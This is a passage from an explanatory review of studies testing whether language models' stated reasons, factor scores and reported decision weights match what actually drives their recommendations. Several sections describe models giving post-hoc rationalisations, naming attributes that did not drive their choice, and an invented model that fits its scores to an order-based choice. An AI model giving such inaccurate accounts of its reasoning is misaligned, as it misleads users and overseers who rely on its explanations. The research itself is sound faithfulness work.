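Conversely, raters can clearly distinguish the factors, agree on them, and still reach different verdicts. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of replies. The models chose an overall winner and, in separate requests, judged which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and detail. They answered each attribute question twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and a judgement counted only if it was the same both times.

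Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of attribute judgements when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners. These figures exclude two small models that mostly chose whichever reply came second.

Cao and colleagues also gave 23 hand-picked cases to seven people. In the last case, a user asks for help completing a rhyme that begins "Off with your". Reply A says the rhyme is unfamiliar, offers a version with several caveats and asks for more context. Reply B is two short rhyming lines. All seven people agreed that A was more qualified (more hedged) and that B was more direct, but two preferred A and five preferred B. The models split 8 to 13 on the same case. Across all 23 cases, pairs of people agreed on 92.3 per cent of attribute judgements and 62.1 per cent of overall preferences.

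The human cases don't show how common the pattern is, because the researchers chose them to make the differences easy to see. The models' high agreement depends on discarding judgements that changed with the order of the replies. With a single reading of each attribute, the models agreed on 76.5 per cent of attributes and 76.7 per cent of winners, so the gap between the two disappears. Agreement was also lower on some important attributes. Among judges that chose different winners, it was 66.0 per cent for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2 per cent for factual accuracy.

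Models can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of texts that used graded criteria.

Two judges can agree on the factors and still reach different verdicts. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had at least 20 stable attribute judgements in common and agreed on every one. The judges chose different winners in 14.5 per cent of these cases. They may have weighted the attributes differently, and the weights that Cao and colleagues estimated did differ between models. But they may also have disagreed about how much more of an attribute one reply had, which the judgements don't record, or about attributes left out of the comparison. When the researchers required at least 40 shared judgements, the figure fell to 7.5 per cent, although this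 also changed which cases qualified.

Two models could likewise give the same scores for two jobs and recommend different jobs. But the attribute questions in *JudgeProfile* are mostly descriptive, so people who disagree about whether caveats are good can still agree on which reply has more of them. A rating for long-term benefit is partly a value judgement, so a preference for one option can more easily influence it.

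### Why good prediction is not enough

Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's verdicts from its attribute judgements, using weights estimated for that judge. The predictions were right 82.2 per cent of the time on average. This is much more encouraging than DeepSeek-R1-32B's R² of 0.10, although accuracy and R² are different measures and a regression has more information to use with 87 attributes than with five.

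The researchers then replaced each judge's attribute judgements with the majority judgements of the whole panel and estimated the weights again. Accuracy in predicting each judge's verdicts barely changed, at 82.0 per cent. A model's factor scores can therefore predict its verdict because they describe the options well, even if they do not record how the model decided.

Scores can also predict the verdict because the model fitted them to it. A model could always recommend the option the user mentions first, then give that option 8 on every factor and the other option 5. Any positive weights would reproduce all of its recommendations, so the scores would pass the test even though the order of the options determined the advice and the scores were only a rationalisation. A halo effect is a milder version of the same problem. A later section covers experiments on whether making a choice before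 scoring changes the scores.

The imaginary model also shows why factor collapse makes the weights impossible to recover. If risk and long-term benefit always get the same score, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit exactly as well as 0.1 and 0.9, so the regression can predict every recommendation without showing which factor mattered.

### What a poor fit establishes

A poor fit means the listed scores, combined using stable weights, don't fully account for the advice. The scores could still be accurate if, for example, the model reported four factors and left out a fifth that also mattered, such as the user's health.

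Random variation also limits the fit. If a fifth of the variation in a model's verdicts came from chance differences between repeated answers to the same question, factor scores from a separate request could explain at most 80 per cent of the variation. Researchers can estimate this limit by repeating each question. In Sunkavalli's audit, differences between repeats made up only 7.8 per cent of the variation in total essay scores. Noise on that scale would explain little of the gap that Feuer and colleagues found, though comparisons between two close options may well be noisier.

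When a model gives advice, the weights may also change for good reasons. The two recommendations about flats at the start of this section are inconsistent if they went to the same person, but not if the second went to someone with much less money. Researchers can test for this by estimating separate weights for different kinds of user, and for missing factors by adding more factors to the list. If the fit is still poor after both changes, and noise is too small to explain it, something other than the reported scores probably influenced the recommendations.

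A single reply is sometimes enough to show that the scores don't add up to the recommendation. If the recommended option scores no higher than the alternative on any factor, and lower on at least one, no positive weights can give it the higher total. Either the recommendation depended on something outside the list, or the model made a mistake in the scores or the recommendation.

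## Is the factor a model names the one that drove its choice?

When a model rates the options itself, its ratings may follow from its preference. Researchers can avoid this by stating the facts of each case in the prompt, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. They can then vary each fact separately over hundreds of cases and see which changes affect the choice. Freedman and Toni did this to compare the factor a model names as most important with the *driver*. The driver is the factor that most supported the chosen option, according to an analysis of the model's choices.

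### The decision problems

Each option is low, medium or high on four attributes, which depend on the setting.

| Setting | Attributes | What the model should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Efficacy, adherence, safety, durability | Patients' outcome over five years |
| Policy | Effectiveness, compliance, safety, implementation ease | A community's outcome over five years |
| Software | Capability, adoption ease, reliability, maintainability | A small engineering team's outcome over five years |

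Freedman and Toni kept only pairs where each option is better on at least one attribute, so every choice involves a trade-off. They made the objectives vague to avoid implying that one answer was correct.

In each setting, they used 400 problems to estimate a model's weights and another 100 to test them. Every problem appeared in four versions, covering two orders of the attributes and both ways of assigning the options to A and B. The model answered each version three times, which gave 4,800 answers for estimation and 1,200 for testing.

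The four models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, all fairly small. Each ran in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" mode. For the two GPT-5 models, the modes differed only in reasoning effort (low rather than minimal), and for Ministral they were two separately trained versions.

In one request, the model chose an option and named the most important attribute for that choice, in a short line such as "B. Capability". In another request, with a fresh context, it gave the 0 to 1 decisiveness scores described earlier and did not choose an option.

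### From choices to weights to a driver

To estimate the weights, Freedman and Toni code low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. For each attribute they subtract option B's level from option A's, which gives a difference d between −2 and 2. They then fit a logistic regression for each model, mode and setting:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1d1 + β2d2 + β3d3 + β4d4

Here p is the probability that the model chooses A. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when both options are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. β0 measures any general tendency to pick A, and the other βs are the model's *revealed weights*. The regression finds the β values that make the model's actual choices most probable.

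This is close to the weighted sum in the job example, except that the weights don't have to add up to 1 and the result is a probability. The more consistently a model follows the same priorities, the larger its weights are.

As in the job example, an attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference (β × d). The driver is the attribute with the largest positive contribution if the equation predicts A, or the most negative contribution if it predicts B.

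In an invented case, drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, adherence and durability, but two levels worse on safety.

| Attribute | Weight | Difference (A minus B) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Durability | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | +0.2 |

If β0 is zero, log-odds of 0.2 mean a 55 per cent chance of choosing A. The equation therefore narrowly predicts A, and efficacy is the driver because it supports A the most. Safety has the largest contribution, but it favours B.

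### What the models named

The equation correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on the test problems. A version with equal weights predicted 69.2 per cent, and counting which option was better on more attributes predicted 63.4 per cent. The models therefore had fairly stable priorities that these simpler rules miss.

The models were worse at reporting those priorities. The attribute they named drove the choice in 61.0 per cent of cases, and the attribute with the highest decisiveness score did so in 61.3 per cent.

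The rates behind these averages vary widely. The named attribute matched the driver 85.2 per cent of the time for GPT-5-mini on policies in thinking mode, but only 36.8 per cent for GPT-5-nano on software in non-thinking mode. For GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen, the rate was higher in thinking mode in all three settings. Ministral's thinking version did worse in all three, but its choices were also harder to predict, with about 65 per cent predicted correctly.

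Freedman and Toni checked whether models name attributes at random by replacing durability in the drug problems with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these irrelevant attributes in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of cases, and the equation rarely identified them as the driver (1.1 to 1.6 per cent). This rules out random naming, but the test is easy, because a model without access to its own priorities could still pass it using the fact that a label's border doesn't help patients.

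Some of the disagreement comes from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni measured the gap between the two largest contributions in favour of the option the model chose. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent in the quarter with the largest gap. For the decisiveness scores, the figures were 55.3 and 18.8 per cent.

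A large gap between two attributes doesn't mean the choice between the options was easy. In the invented case, efficacy favours A much more strongly than adherence does, at 1.2 against 0.5, but the choice between the drugs is almost even.

The form of the equation made little difference. One alternative gave a two-level difference its own weight instead of counting it as exactly twice a one-level difference. Another estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences. Under these alternatives, 60.9 and 60.5 per cent of named attributes matched the driver. Any two of the three equations gave the same driver in 93 to 96 per cent of cases, so a few of the mismatches may depend on the choice of equation.

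Freedman and Toni also tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen, both without thinking, on plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, with six attributes instead of four. The equation predicted more of Qwen's choices than GPT-5-mini's (89.0 against 84.7 per cent), but Qwen named the attribute that drove its choice less often (56.0 against 64.4 per cent of cases).

### How good is 61 per cent?

Even a perfectly faithful model could not have scored 100 per cent, and a model with no insight into its own reasons could have scored well above zero. The result therefore does not establish that the models were wrong about their reasons in two cases out of five.

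The 61.0 per cent figure uses the driver of the choice that the equation *predicted*, but the model chose the other option in about a fifth of cases. In the invented case, a model that chose drug B and sensibly named safety would count as a mismatch, because the equation predicted A, with efficacy as the driver. A model that always names an attribute favouring its own choice can't match the driver in these cases, so it can't score above about 80 per cent. On policies, GPT-5-mini scored 85.2 per cent, close to its limit of 89.0.

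Freedman and Toni do not give a chance rate. The 25 per cent expected from a blind guess among four attributes is too low a baseline, because the table shows which attributes favour a model's choice, and there are often only one or two. If the levels are drawn evenly and the weights resemble those the paper prints for two of the models, picking at random among the attributes that favour the predicted option would find the driver about 63 per cent of the time. Because the models chose the other option in a fifth of cases, the rate falls to about 50 per cent.

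The decisiveness scores have different limits. Freedman and Toni take the attribute with the highest score whichever option it favours, while the driver must favour the predicted option. In the invented case, perfectly accurate scores would be highest for safety, since 1.8 is the largest contribution in either direction, but this would count as a mismatch because the driver is efficacy. Under the same assumptions, perfectly accurate scores would match the driver about 87 per cent of the time. Random scores would match about 35 per cent, because the researchers set the score to zero for any attribute on which the options tie.

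| | Attribute named with the choice | Attribute with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with the table in view (estimate) | 50% | 35% |
| Actual result | 61.0% | 61.3% |
| Perfectly accurate reports (estimate) | 80% | 87% |

The named attributes' accuracy is only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect, a much weaker result than comparing 61 with 25 per cent would suggest. A model could get most of the way to 61 per cent by post-hoc rationalisation, choosing first and then naming any attribute that made the choice look good.

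The scores are about halfway from guessing to perfect accuracy, but that doesn't show they are more faithful. A model could beat random scores by giving high scores to attributes with a two-level difference, even if those scores didn't reflect its own weights. The near tie between 61.0 and 61.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. A fairer comparison would use the factor that drove the model's actual choice and consider only the scores of attributes that favour that choice.

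On software, GPT-5-nano named the driver 36.8 per cent of the time, which is below even the estimate for guessing, although the equation predicted 86.5 per cent of its choices. It must often have favoured another attribute, perhaps one that sounds important in software generally.

The raw decisiveness scores show a related confusion. Attributes on which the options tie should score 0, and in three of the thinking setups they almost always did. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen without thinking, and Ministral with it, gave tied attributes a positive score in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. These scores averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes that differed. The models were apparently scoring partly how important an attribute is in general, although their instructions were to score how decisive the *difference* was. This error doesn't affect the 61.3 per cent figure, because the researchers set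 the scores for tied attributes to zero, but a user who read the raw scores would still see it.

The scores were also more repeatable than the direct answers. When Freedman and Toni compared answers to different versions and repeats of the same problem, two sets of scores had the same top attribute 68.7 per cent of the time, while two direct answers named the same attribute 62.4 per cent of the time. But the attribute that most often scored highest matched the one that drove the choice no more often than the attribute the model most often named did. A model can give the same wrong reason every time, so getting the same answer again is weak evidence that the reason is faithful.

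### Taking a factor away

The regression identifies the factor that drove a choice by applying average weights to that single case. Freedman and Toni checked its results with two counterfactual tests. *Equalise* sets an attribute to medium for both options, and *drop* removes it from the prompt. Equalising is the cleaner change, because a model may guess the missing levels when an attribute is dropped.

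These tests, run on GPT-5-mini with drugs, Qwen with policies and Ministral with software, found 314 cases in which the attribute the model named was not the one that drove its choice.

| Change to the case | Choice changed when the driver was removed | Choice changed when the named attribute was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Equalise | 59.6% | 30.6% |

This is the study's best evidence that the models sometimes named the wrong reasons. If the mismatches had come only from errors in the regression, removing the named attribute should have had at least as much effect as removing the driver.

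The difference between the columns is more informative than the percentages, because some choices would have changed even if nothing had been removed. Averaged over all models and settings, two direct answers to the same unaltered problem differed about 27 per cent of the time, although this includes the effect of reordering the attributes and options. Freedman and Toni do not report how often the choices in these 314 cases changed when nothing was removed.

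Such a test also can't identify by itself which factor drove the choice. In the invented case, A leads by only 0.2. Equalising efficacy would switch the choice to B, but so would equalising adherence or durability, even though durability contributes just 0.3. If the drugs had tied on safety, A would lead by 2.0, and equalising any other single factor would not reverse the choice. Even equalising efficacy, which supplies more than half of that lead, would leave A ahead by 0.8. Whether removing a factor changes the choice therefore depends on both how much the factor contributed and how close the choice was.

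Freedman and Toni found that equalising an attribute changed the named attribute more often than it changed the choice. In the hospital problems, for example, equalising threat reduction changed 23.8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's choices and 43.0 per cent of the attributes it named. A faithful model would behave in the same way. Once the drugs tie on efficacy, efficacy can't be the main reason for choosing A, so the model should name something else even if it still chooses A. Freedman and Toni instead take the difference as a sign that the models' reasons are less stable than their choices.

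In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran counterfactual tests on more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They tested five models in eight configurations, with GPT-5.4 run at four levels of reasoning. Each model read an invented client profile with 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals, recommended one of 13 financial advisers, and ranked the three features it said had most influenced its recommendation.

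Pawar and colleagues then measured each feature's necessity and sufficiency. *Necessity* is how often the recommendation changes when the feature takes a very different value. *Sufficiency* is how often the recommendation stays the same when the model sees only that feature and the other 17 are marked as unknown. The original prompt told the models to consider both when ranking the features.

The models' rankings had an average correlation of about 0.35 with each measure. This is low, since swapping the first two features in a ranking of three still gives a correlation of 0.5 with the correct order. On either measure, in about 58 per cent of responses the model left out at least one feature that scored higher than the weakest one it named.

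Changing the first feature on the model's list altered the recommendation 73 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the second and 48 per cent for the third. But changing the strongest feature the model left out altered it 70 per cent of the time.

The comparison is rather unfavorable to the models. It sets the best of 15 unnamed features against the worst of three named ones, and each score comes from only three trials, so the top score among the 15 will often be high partly by chance. The necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named features were also only weakly correlated (0.18 to 0.35), so no single ranking could have matched both well.

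Across all clients, the features that the models named most often were also the ones that mattered most, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity. The models' stated reasons may therefore reflect which features matter in general better than which ones mattered for a particular client. But averaging over many clients also removes noise, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to name. Without reasoning, it left out a feature with higher sufficiency than at least one it named in 76 per cent of responses. This fell to 40 per cent at the highest reasoning effort. The order of the named features did not improve as steadily.

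### Recovering weights from realistic cases

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used the same basic method on more realistic cases. They wrote 10,800 software developer profiles using typical details from a European freelance marketplace, covering every combination of features such as experience, skills, daily rate and first name. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each profile with 16 project descriptions and rated the developer's chance of being hired from 0 to 10.

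Experienced developers tend to charge more, so real profiles would make it hard to separate the weight of experience from the weight of price. Using every combination of features removes such correlations, which lets a regression estimate how much each feature changes the score compared with a candidate who meets all the requirements.

| Difference from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
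| One year of experience instead of the required five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Substantially different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

The regression explained 90 per cent of the variation in the scores, and a more flexible statistical model explained 93 per cent. Gemini therefore behaved almost as if it were adding up fixed amounts for each feature.

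The daily rate shows why the form of the regression can matter. Gemini gave lower scores to developers who charged either less or more than the client offered. In a regression with a single weight for the rate, these penalties would largely have cancelled out, making the rate seem unimportant. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this by estimating a separate effect for each rate.

The weights also changed with the task. When Gemini ranked three developers against each other, matching skills became by far the most important feature, while experience and reputation mattered much less. Weights estimated from scores may therefore misidentify what drove a recommendation made by direct comparison.

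With these weights, researchers could find the main reason for an individual score. If a developer with one year of experience wanted to work remotely on an on-site project, inexperience would lower the score by 2.25 points and the preference for remote work would lower it by 0.5. A faithful explanation of the low score should therefore mention inexperience.

Gemini wrote a short justification with every score, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not test these justifications against the weights. In one they quote, a developer with a low rate is rated poorly because the rate "may indicate limited experience". However, the profile already states the developer's years of experience, and the penalty for a low rate applies on average across all levels of experience. The justification could be faithful, or it could be a plausible reason given for a penalty with another cause.

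Researchers can recover weights cleanly here because they wrote the features into the profiles. With ordinary advice, they would first have to measure qualities such as long-term benefit, and a poor measure could make an honest report look false. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found this problem when comparing the qualities people said they valued in AI responses with the responses they rated highly. People's stated values were almost unrelated to their ratings when the researchers measured the qualities with simple features of the text, but positively related when they used other participants' impressions of those qualities.

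Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, compared the reasons models gave with how much each hotel feature affected their choices. They had 12 models choose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned features and give a reason in one or two sentences. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main experiment. A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0 points. Belonging to a chain lowered the chance by only 1.8 points, but one model mentioned chains or brands in up to 55 per cent of its reasons.

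Overall, the features the models mentioned most were roughly the ones that affected their choices most. But this comparison pools thousands of reasons, so it can't establish whether any one of them was faithful. Suppose rating decides half of a model's choices and price decides the other half. The model could cite the wrong one every time, and the totals would still match.

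## Can a model report how much weight it gives each factor?

Freedman and Toni checked one named factor against one choice at a time. Reporting the weights of all the factors is harder, and a model's ordinary preferences are a poor test of this ability because they tend to be sensible. A model that usually recommends the cheaper of two similar flats will probably also report that price matters, but it could be repeating what most people want, without any information about its own choices.

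Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this problem by giving two models preferences that nobody could guess.

### Random preferences

The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, that is, they trained the finished models further, on choices made by 100 characters. Each character always faced the same kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options always differed on the same five factors, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height.

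For each character, Plunkett and colleagues drew five random weights between −100 and 100. A negative weight means the character prefers less of something. The character chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They trained each model on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in total, but never included the weights in the examples.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the revealed weights with a logistic regression. These weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly.

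To get the reported weights, the researchers showed the model two options and asked it to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily it had weighted each factor in deciding between them. The model had to give the five numbers without stating its decision. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers.

The model can't guess the weights from common sense, because a Macbeth with random preferences is as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. It also can't work them out from its earlier choices, because each choice and each report was made in a separate context.

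If fine-tuning had not completely replaced a model's original preferences, its revealed weights would still partly reflect common sense, so sensible guesses would be partly right. Plunkett and colleagues therefore also asked the original models, without fine-tuning, for their weights. The table shows how closely each set of reports matched the revealed weights of the fine-tuned models.

| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
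|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model, also trained on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were almost useless, so guessing can't explain the fine-tuned models' 0.54 and 0.50. The fine-tuned models had some information about their own weights.

### What a correlation of 0.54 leaves unexplained

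Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in its revealed weights, and GPT-4o-mini's for 25 per cent.

The following invented weights for one character have a correlation of 0.54.

| Factor | Revealed weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling height | 100 | 60 |
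| Natural light | 60 | −20 |
| Floor area | 20 | 80 |
| Walkability | −40 | 20 |
| Quiet | −80 | −50 |

The report correctly shows that this character likes high ceilings and dislikes quiet. But it ranks floor area first, which had the least influence on the choices, and gives the wrong direction for natural light and walkability. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve around zero, reports with a correlation of 0.54 would have the right direction about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

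Measurement error could explain some of the shortfall, because 50 choices give only an estimate of the five weights. But these estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the random weights, so the standard correction for measurement error would raise GPT-4o's correlation from 0.54 to at most 0.64.

The correlation also covers all 500 weights at once, so a model could have been very accurate about some characters and very inaccurate about others. It doesn't measure whether the reported weights are the right size, so a model that reported exactly half of every weight would still score 1.

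### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on the reporting task. They gave each model the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

The researchers used the random weights, not the revealed ones, as the correct answers. The two sets probably differed because the models kept some common sense from before the fine-tuning, and the researchers did not want the models to improve just by learning to report it. A model that reported the random weights perfectly would have scored only 0.84 or 0.87, and the trained models came fairly close to that.

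The improvement also carried over to preferences that the researchers had not instilled. They had the models choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, based on the models' existing preferences. After the training on reports, the correlation between reported and revealed weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This result is the most relevant to ordinary advice but also the least secure, because the weights were not randomly assigned. A model's existing preferences about cereal are presumably sensible, so it could report them fairly well from common sense. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. A model that took −100 to 100 as a scale of importance might give price an 80 instead of −80, and examples with negative numbers would correct this without teaching it more about its own choices.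 The experiment did not include a comparison with reports from a different model, which could have tested these explanations.

Training has also improved simpler reports of whether a user's suggestion influenced an answer, as *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes.

### Accurate reports without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning could have changed how the models chose and, separately, inclined them to describe the new preferences correctly. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. For example, training on Macbeth's choices might lead a model to pick condos with high ceilings and, independently, to associate Macbeth with high ceilings. The model's report would be true, but it wouldn't depend on whatever produces the choices, so it could stay the same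 if something later changed them.

This matters in practice because, as Morris and Plunkett point out, a model's stored facts about itself may fail in unfamiliar situations. Training can't supply a fact for every context.

Researchers disagree about how likely this explanation is. Lindsey views such results more favourably in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He cites an experiment in which a model could describe its learned preference for risk even though the researchers had instilled it using only a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activations. He infers that such awareness comes at least partly from introspection.

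Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls but set a stricter standard for introspection. They argue that a model introspects only if it represents its own internal states as such, and doesn't merely use them. They note that a model also uses its internal states when it judges whether a film review is positive, and that nobody calls that introspection.

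Factor scores are faithful if they depend on the same thing as the advice, so someone reading them doesn't need the model to pass this stricter test.

### Replications on newer models

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and then tested that dependence. Plunkett worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent.

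Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters, with no training on reports. All five learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between revealed and intended weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new weights. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights ended up negatively correlated with the revealed ones, which is worse than guessing. They have no firm explanation for this.

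With better training settings, the largest model did much better, but its reports improved long after its choices.

| Training steps | Revealed and intended weights | Revealed and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues got the 0.83 by trying 15 randomly drawn combinations of settings and picking the best, judged partly by how accurate the reports were, so it doesn't show what is typical. When they tried 15 combinations on two Gemma-4 models, only some runs of the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, produced both good choices and accurate reports. In every other run where the model learned to choose well, the correlation for reports was 0.3 or less. A model can therefore follow a set of weights closely and still be unable to report them.

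Whether the reports are accurate seems to depend on where in the model the preferences are stored. A language model processes text through a series of layers. In the largest Qwen3 model, the version that gave accurate reports stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the version that gave inaccurate ones. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, fine-tuning only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more accurate reports than fine-tuning all of them. When the researchers fine-tuned only later layers, the reports were useless or worse. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it.

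They also compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, one with accurate reports and one without. For each model, they estimated how much each fine-tuned component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular model's reports are wrong.

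This is evidence against causal bypassing in the accurate models, because it suggests that their choices and reports partly rely on the same components. It doesn't show that the models observe themselves choosing, since they may use one stored preference both to choose and to report. Even then, the report would depend on what drives the choice.

### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a series of studies in which people could not accurately say what had influenced their judgements of a film or their choice of socks. Many psychologists concluded that people's explanations of their own behaviour are largely rationalisations.

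Other early studies compared the weights people reported with weights estimated from their judgements. Cash and Oppenheimer argue in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (2024) that these studies gave noisy results and often needed more than 100 judgements per person, which may have tired people into using shortcuts. Their method, the *Knowledge of Weights* paradigm, needs about a dozen choices. In their first study, people chose 14 times among three imaginary homes that differed on six factors. They then rated each factor's importance from 1 to 9 and, separately, divided 100 per cent among the factors.

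Cash and Oppenheimer told people to report the weights they had used in those choices, not how important the factors seemed when they were asked. The same distinction matters when prompting a language model. In a later study, people who scored better on some of the paradigm's measures made choices they were happier with, which suggests knowing one's own weights is useful.

*Worth the Weight*, a more recent preprint, applies this paradigm to language models and 436 people, and concludes that modern models know their decision weights accurately. But the paradigm measures preferences the chooser already has, so a model could again do well by using common sense.

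*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people know how much weight they give each factor much better than Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests. About 300 people in each of three studies made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine factors, and then reported how they had chosen. The table gives the average correlation between the weights each person reported and the weights their choices revealed.

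| Choices | Everyone | Without people who used a single factor |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44 for the homes.

People could have worked out their weights by remembering their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned more for more accurate guesses about that person's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than those of the people who made the choices. These people must have had some information that the observers lacked, and Morris and colleagues think introspection is a plausible source.

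Plunkett and colleagues give 0.80 as the highest correlation found in people and describe their trained models, at about 0.75, as similarly accurate. The highest correlation for people in Morris and colleagues' paper is 0.86, and the comparison is also rough. The people had just made 100 choices that they could remember, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The models had neither advantage. The human figures are also averages of separate correlations for each person, while the models' figures pool all the characters.

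A full weighted sum best fitted the choices of only 40 per cent of people in Morris and colleagues' studies. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important factor. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this complication by training their models on choices that followed a weighted sum exactly. A model giving ordinary advice could also use a shortcut, and then even an accurate list of weights would not fully describe how it chose.

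### When stated priorities and decisions differ

Without special training, models can be quite bad at stating their priorities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. For each case, a model could diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate request, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill.

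The weights here are the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and deferring. Suppose a patient has a 15 per cent chance of being ill and the penalty for a false alarm is 1. Diagnosing the illness then has an expected penalty of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. If the penalty for a missed illness is 4, ruling the illness out has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, so ruling it out is better than diagnosing it. If the penalty for a missed illness is 10, the expected penalty of ruling it out rises to 1.50, and diagnosing it is better. Deferring is best whenever its penalty is lower than both expected penalties.

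Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions. They also asked each model what costs it would use, in general and for particular cases. They then used the model's own probabilities to calculate which decision each set of costs implied, and how often the model had made that decision.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, for the case | Revealed costs |
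|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking about a particular case did not reliably help, and it made DeepSeek-R1's answers worse.

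The comparison favours the revealed costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the models' decisions, while the models had to state theirs without seeing any decisions. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time. A very low cost of deferring is enough to match those decisions, and they contain little information about how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. For Llama, the stated costs for particular cases did about as well as the revealed ones. But GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made the decision its stated costs implied only about a quarter of the time, and the method alone can't explain a failure that large.

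Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a different kind of mismatch in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. They gave mostly older models a standard questionnaire about risk. The models rated activities such as extreme sports as very risky, but often showed less concern than people do when asked about taking such risks.

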